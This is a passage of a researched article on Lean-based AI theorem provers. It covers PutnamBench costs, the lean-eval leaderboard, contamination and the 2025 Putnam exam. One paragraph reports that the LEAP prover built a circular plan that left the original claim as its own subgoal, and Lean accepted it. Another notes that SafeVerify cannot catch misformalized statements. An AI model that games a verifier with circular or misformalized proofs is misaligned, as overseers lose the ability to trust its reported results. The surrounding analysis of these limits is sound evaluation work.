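| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Goedel-Architect | 642 | $5.80 |
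| Gemini 3.1 Pro | h1, with a spending limit | 642 | $6.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanize loop | 670 | $44.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | h1 | 670 | $9.17 |

The h1 paper presents its 598 as a win over Goedel-Architect's 597 with the same model, but its own cost table also lists the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro for the 597 run. The cleanest comparison is between the two results of 508, which cost almost the same. The difference of 39 cents is not strong evidence that h1 is cheaper, because Meta ran DeepSeek on its own machines and had to estimate how much of the input a commercial service would have billed at a reduced rate. The results do show that Goedel-Architect's blueprints brought no clear advantage on PutnamBench.

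Earlier comparisons made elaborate designs look better by using a weak baseline. In Goedel-Architect's comparison, a simple loop with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5 percent of a 200-problem subset in 32 attempts. The same model in h1 solved 89 percent of the full benchmark in one attempt.

How a loop connects the model to Lean matters much more. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 test problems and h1 solved 69. On 1972 B4, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 compilations, 175 of which failed because the model tried to load library files that don't exist. h1 loads all of Mathlib in advance, and it solved the problem with 20 edits for 15 cents.

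The summaries help too. Without them, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 554 problems instead of 598. How often h1 summarizes also matters. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 50 of the 100 problems when it summarized after every step, 72 when it waited ten steps and 60 when it waited 200. Frequent summaries discard useful context, while a very long history seems to make the model less effective.

Zhang and colleagues give more credit to the design of the harness. On the first 50 PutnamBench problems, the open model Kimi K3 solved 1 when they called it directly, 4 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 47 in their full loop. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3, 46 and 50 in the same three setups. These results are provisional, and the full loop uses more computation. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 13 of the 50 even in the full loop, yet the smaller V4 Flash solved 598 of 672 in h1. V4 Pro's low score therefore probably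 reflects the harness or the budget more than the model's limits.

Planning may still help on harder theorems. MerLean, a harness that splits theorems recursively, proved a result in group theory in about three hours with Claude Opus 4.7. Eleven attempts by h1 with the same model failed, at a total cost of $6,000. h1 later proved it with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a stronger model could prove it without a prescribed plan.

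### The last two problems

A caption in the h1 paper states that h1 with GPT-5.5 solves "every solvable problem", although the run solved 670 of 672. The appendix lists the two unsolved problems as 2013 A5 and 2021 A6. The Lean statement of 2013 A5, the problem about areas of triangles, had already gone through several faulty versions, and the maintainers corrected it again after h1's main run. In 2021 A6, the task is to determine whether P(2) must be composite if P is a polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1 that factors into two nonconstant polynomials with integer coefficients. The paper reports no error in that problem's Lean statement.

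The team then made eight new attempts at each problem on the corrected benchmark. Seven succeeded on 2013 A5 and one on 2021 A6, which brought h1 to 672 as well. So the word "solvable" could have excluded at most one of the two problems, whose statement was faulty at the time, while 2021 A6 was merely difficult. The two problems added about $5,800 to a run that had cost about $6,200 for everything else, and raised the average from $9.17 to $17.86 per problem. The $17.86 figure assumes that all attempts at a problem stop once one succeeds. Counting everything the team spent, the average was $20.99.

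### Why one attempt is no longer a fixed budget

In a loop, one attempt can last as long as the developer allows, so even pass@1 doesn't set the amount of computation. Aleph checked code with Lean up to 37,061 times on one problem, which Logical Intelligence counts as a single attempt. h1 needed 1,123 summaries before it proved 1992 B3, also in one attempt.

The h1 team therefore reports how many problems a system solves within a given spending limit. If cᵢ is the amount the system would spend on problem i without the limit, and B is the limit, then the average cost over n problems is

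(1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, B).

Suppose a system proves one problem after spending $1 and another after $5, but never proves a third. With a limit of $2 per problem, it solves one problem at an average cost of (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about $1.67. With a limit of $10, it solves two at an average of (1 + 5 + 10)/3, or about $5.33, and both results are pass@1.

Average cost also depends on which problems are included. In the example with the $10 limit, the average over solved problems alone is $3. Aleph's early reports also averaged over solved problems alone. Its first run left 160 problems unsolved, and if each had used its full $100, the average over all 660 would have been about $42 instead of $23. The two averages are equal once a system has solved every problem, but Aleph's $74 and h1's $17.86 are still hard to compare because h1 had a newer model.

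### A harder test

With several systems solving all or nearly all 672 problems, PutnamBench can no longer rank the best provers by how many they solve. Developers now also compare them on lean-eval, a set of 304 theorems with a public leaderboard. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the theorems should be hard to prove in Lean but usually have a known proof in ordinary language. It should be possible to state them mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. One of them is about cyclotomic integers, which are sums of roots of unity. Anyone can submit solutions, and Comparator checks them.

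Axiom Math's AxiomProver leads lean-eval with 264 solved problems. Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported that their own system was in first place with 251, ahead of AxiomProver's 246. OpenAI's official result for GPT-5.6 was 112. In a test on 100 of the problems, with up to 150 hours of running time, GPT-5.6 solved 34 in Codex and made no progress after about 30 hours. In the Humanize loop, it kept finding proofs and reached 63.

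## The 2025 Putnam exam: formal solutions to new problems

A test can also be too easy if its solutions are already known. PutnamBench's maintainers publish no formal proofs, but anyone can find written solutions to past exams through Kiran Kedlaya's *Putnam Archive*, and language models have probably trained on many of them. A prover that has memorized a solution only has to translate it into Lean. In their paper on the benchmark *Putnam-AXIOM* (unrelated to the company Axiom Math), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) warn that such contamination increasingly compromises mathematical benchmarks. They used a program to generate 100 altered Putnam problems that models can't have seen. A new exam also avoids contamination, as long as the model's training ended before the solutions came out.

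It's unclear how much a known solution helps. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each of 60 olympiad-style problems in Lean 128 times. It solved 20 percent of the easier half and 3.3 percent of the harder half, whether or not it received a correct written proof. Its main difficulty was writing valid Lean.

An informal proof may help much more in a harness that helps the model repair its Lean errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Numina-Lean-Agent* that their system, which runs Claude Opus 4.5 in the coding agent Claude Code, solved 4 of the 12 problems from 2025 without its tool for writing informal proofs and 11 with it. But the tool calls a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the gain also includes that model's ability to find the proofs.

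The *h1* team acknowledges that it can't measure what closed models saw in training. Its appendix on the question compares the release dates of models and benchmarks. A model released before the exam can't have learned the solutions, but one released later might have.

### AxiomProver on exam day

The exam took place on 6 December 2025. Supervisors downloaded the problems that morning and could not return the problem sheets to students until after Monday 8 December, according to the MAA's *2025 Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025). Axiom Math received the problems from an official proctor as each session began, according to its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The company's system, AxiomProver, had solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean when the exam ended at 4 p.m. Pacific time, and it solved the other four over the following days.

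Early reports that AxiomProver had solved nine problems came before it had finished. Blockchain.News' *AxiomProver Solves 9 of 12 Putnam Problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker* (2025) relays posts in which Axiom reported eight solved problems at 3:58 p.m. and nine by noon the next day.

Axiom published all twelve proofs with the time and tokens each one took. These are six of them:

| Problem | Solved during the exam | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
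|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | yes | 185 | 6 million | 556 |
| A4 | yes | 107 | 8 million | 960 |
| A5 | no | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| B3 | yes | 43 | 2.9 million | 340 |
| B4 | no | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 |
| B5 | yes | 354 | 18 million | 1,495 |

The times Axiom lists don't quite fit the claim of eight solutions during the exam. Only five of the eight took less than three hours by its count. The afternoon session lasted three hours, but Axiom lists 354 minutes for B5 and 270 for B1, and counts both as solved in time. The company doesn't explain this, but it may have added up the time of agents that worked in parallel. AxiomProver also had until the end of the day for the morning problems, which students had to hand in after three hours.

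The published code includes a command that checks the proofs with SafeVerify, and all twelve pass. But SafeVerify can't detect a misformalization, and Axiom doesn't say who wrote the formal statements or whether they contained the answers to A2, A3, A4 and A5, which all ask for one. AxiomProver may have written the statements itself, as it does for research problems, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Other systems later proved all twelve problems from statements by other teams, which shows that a perfect score is possible without Axiom's wording. The eight solutions on exam day still depend on that wording.

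### A5: a short argument and a very long proof

A5 is about the pattern of rises and falls in a permutation of 1, …, n. The pattern has a + wherever the next number is larger and a − wherever it is smaller, so 1, 3, 2 has the pattern + −. The problem is to find the patterns s that maximize f(s), the number of permutations with pattern s. The answer is the alternating patterns. For n = 3, + − and − + have two permutations each, while + + and − − have one each.

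Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same idea, which is to cut the permutation at its largest or smallest number. If that number is in position k, there are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose which of the remaining numbers go to its left, and the two sides don't affect each other. Every permutation has one largest and one smallest number, so counting both kinds of cut counts it twice:

2f(s) = Σ C(n − 1, k − 1) · f(left part) · f(right part).

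The sum covers the positions where the largest or smallest number can be. Each end of the permutation can hold exactly one of the two. A position between the ends can hold one only if the sign changes there, because the largest number must have + before it and − after it, and the smallest must have the reverse. For n = 3, the pattern + − gives (1 + 2 + 1)/2 = 2, while + + has no middle term and gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

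An alternating pattern changes sign everywhere, so no term is missing. Both parts also alternate, and by induction on n their counts are as large as possible. Any other pattern is missing at least one term.

That is a complete proof on paper. In Lean, AxiomProver needed 2,054 lines and 518 minutes, because every special case and every step of the counting has to be explicit. For example, the Lean proof has to convert the numbers on each side of the cut into permutations of a shorter list and show that none is lost or counted twice.

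A5 was also the hardest problem for other systems. Numina-Lean-Agent repeatedly got stuck on the claim that alternating patterns have the most permutations. Google's LEAP, which splits theorems into lemmas, needed two runs. When Kung and colleagues removed the language model that reviews each proposed split, LEAP failed in all eight attempts. In one attempt, it rewrote a claim about two sets of permutations in terms of their definitions, then reversed the rewriting, which left the original claim as a new subgoal. Lean accepted this circular plan because any claim follows from itself.

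### A4: matrices from vectors on a cone

The task in A4 is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 real k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its two neighbors but with none of the others. (Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.)

One of Axiom's mathematicians found a construction with k = 2025 and suspected that the answer grows with the number of matrices. Another ruled out k = 2 and expected the answer to be 3. The case k = 2 fails because two 2 × 2 matrices that commute with a third also commute with each other, unless the third is a multiple of the identity. Together the two mathematicians found examples that supported k = 3 for circles of up to ten matrices, but they didn't find a general method.

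AxiomProver took each matrix to be the projection onto a unit vector vᵢ in three-dimensional space, Aᵢ = vᵢvᵢᵀ. Then

AᵢAⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) vᵢvⱼᵀ and AⱼAᵢ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) vⱼvᵢᵀ.

If the vectors aren't parallel, these products are equal only when vᵢ · vⱼ = 0, meaning the vectors are perpendicular. The problem is now to find 2,025 vectors where neighbors are perpendicular and no other pairs are.

One solution places the vectors on a cone. Two vectors on directly opposite sides of a cone are perpendicular if each is 45 degrees from the axis. In this solution, each vector is 1012/2025 of a full turn past the previous one, just short of the opposite side, so the cone has to be slightly wider to make neighbors perpendicular. After 2,025 steps the vectors have gone around 1,012 times and returned to the start, so the last vector is also perpendicular to the first. All other pairs are farther from opposite,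 so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

Most of AxiomProver's proof checks that its circle of vectors works, a step Axiom thinks a mathematician would accept as intuitive. By contrast, one of the mathematicians had a solution to B4, an inequality about a matrix of integers, that fits in a single picture, while AxiomProver worked through cases for 1,061 lines.

Joseph Myers considers such comparisons a good reason to test AI on new competitions even when it will probably solve every problem. In Zhao's (2026) chat thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Myers suggested that several systems each make many independent attempts, to show how often they find each known approach. One proof per problem can't show whether AxiomProver generally tends toward geometric proofs.

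### The systems that followed

AxiomProver is the only system with published results from the day of the exam. The others ran later, and results for most of them came out after written solutions were public.

| System | Reported | Solved | Budget or cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | December 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 105 million tokens | 45 hours |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 11 | up to 40 H20 GPU-days per problem | 36 hours |
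| Aristotle | by January 2026 | 10 | not reported | 20 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | January 2026 | 12 | about $1,800 | 65 hours |
| MerLean-Prover | May 2026 | 12 | not reported | 13 hours |
| LEAP | 2026 | 12, in two runs | about 28 million tokens | 14 hours |
| h1 with GPT-5.2 | October 2026 | 12 | $565 | 161 hours |

The total time is the sum of the hours spent on each solved problem. It is a poor measure of efficiency because some systems run much more computation in parallel. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solved 11 problems within nine hours by using a wider parallel search. A problem that used its full 40 GPU-days in that time would have occupied about 107 GPUs.

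Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, missed A5 and B4 in the results that Liu and colleagues list. In two runs for the LEAP comparison, it solved nine of the twelve problems, including B4, but missed A5, B5 and B6. Because the same prover's results differed between the two tests, a difference of one or two problems between systems may be luck.

Numina-Lean-Agent ran without web search and used the Seed-Prover team's formal statements. Liu and colleagues give its budget as roughly $50 per problem, except for $300 on B6 and $1,000 on A5. For A5, it gave the difficult lemma to a separate agent, which got a hint from GPT-5.2 and then wrote the Lean proof. In Liu's (2026) chat thread *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Myers asked whether people had chosen the budgets and the special method after seeing earlier attempts fail, which would make the result closer to a collaboration between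 humans and AI. Liu replied that the team had worked out the budgets afterwards and that the agent had separated the lemma on its own. Yet according to the paper, the team adopted the new strategy after several failed experiments, so the choice doesn't seem to have been entirely the agent's. The $1,000 may also exclude those experiments.

*h1* reports a cleaner result on the same statements. GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems in one run each, with no special method for A5, which cost $81.52. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only seven in the same harness, for $1,429.

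*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and solved A5 in 235 minutes, compared with 34 hours for Numina-Lean-Agent. Costs also fell quickly. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved PutnamBench's own versions of the twelve problems for about $82 in total, almost exactly what A5 alone had cost with GPT-5.2.

### Did known solutions raise the older scores?

Hilbert's results look like evidence that they did. It solved 70 percent of PutnamBench but only 4 of the 12 new problems when Kung and colleagues ran it. If it had an independent 70 percent chance of solving each new problem, it would solve four or fewer about 1 percent of the time.

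But Hilbert needed many attempts per problem to reach 70 percent. At its single-attempt rate of 55.9 percent, it would have about a 10 percent chance of solving four or fewer of the 12 problems. Neither percentage is a proper baseline, because the LEAP comparison allowed two runs of up to seven days per problem and replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2025 exam may also be harder than the average Putnam exam. Hilbert solved B6 but missed A1, which LEAP solved in 13 minutes, so some of its failures may have had little to do with the mathematics.

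Opus 4.5 in h1 gives a better comparison because the model and harness were the same for both sets of problems. It solved 61 of 100 PutnamBench problems with a limit of $20 each, and 7 of the 12 new ones at an average of $119. The success rates are nearly equal, but the new problems cost far more. This may be because solutions to the older problems were already known, or because the new problems are harder.

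Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88 percent of PutnamBench and 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 exam, so its success rate did not drop, but its computing budget was four times as large for the exam.

Known solutions may therefore have made the older problems cheaper to solve, but the best systems don't need them. AxiomProver solved eight problems before solutions were public. The h1 team chose GPT-5.2 because it predates the problems or their published solutions, and h1 has no web search. For the same reason, the team chose a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where h1 also solved all six problems.

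Results from newer models are weaker evidence, but memory alone can't explain them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released after the exam, solved none of the twelve problems in 128 independent attempts at each, but it solved all twelve when run in h1's loop.

### Comparison with the students

Georgia Tech's *Putnam Competition* page reports 4,329 participants in 2025. The MAA published *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* in February 2026. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average was about 10 and the median was 2.

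Each problem is worth ten points, so AxiomProver's eight proofs from exam day would earn 80, far above the median but 30 points below the best student. The ninth, finished the next day, would bring the score to 90. In its posts, Axiom compared the nine solutions with the previous year's results, where they would have ranked first, but they would not have ranked first in 2025. The systems that eventually proved all twelve problems would have outscored every student, but none finished within the exam's six hours.

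Students work alone and have an average of half an hour per problem. The times Axiom lists for its eight solutions add up to almost 22 hours, so AxiomProver must have worked on several at once. Students can also earn partial credit for an incomplete proof, while a Lean proof either passes or fails. Under the students' grading, AxiomProver might have earned a few more points for its unfinished work.

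On the other hand, students don't have to write their proofs in Lean. A2 asks for the best bounds of a certain form on sin x. One step in AxiomProver's proof is that cos x ≤ 1 − 4x²/π² between 0 and π/2. This is obvious from a graph, but it was one of the most laborious parts of the formal proof. In B2, proving that an expression is positive took more than 60 lines, though a person would find it simple.

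The problems that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for provers. Nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed on A6, about powers of 2 that divide terms of a sequence. AxiomProver solved it in 259 minutes, using a clumsy way of differentiating power series that Axiom thinks no human would choose. Axiom also hadn't expected the prover to solve B1, a problem about circles, because the prover has no special geometry software.

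The next exam was scheduled for 5 December 2026, according to Emory's *Meeting* page for its Putnam group. It has four 90-minute sessions instead of two longer ones, with start times set so that students in different time zones work at the same time. No AI results on it seem to have appeared by the following day.
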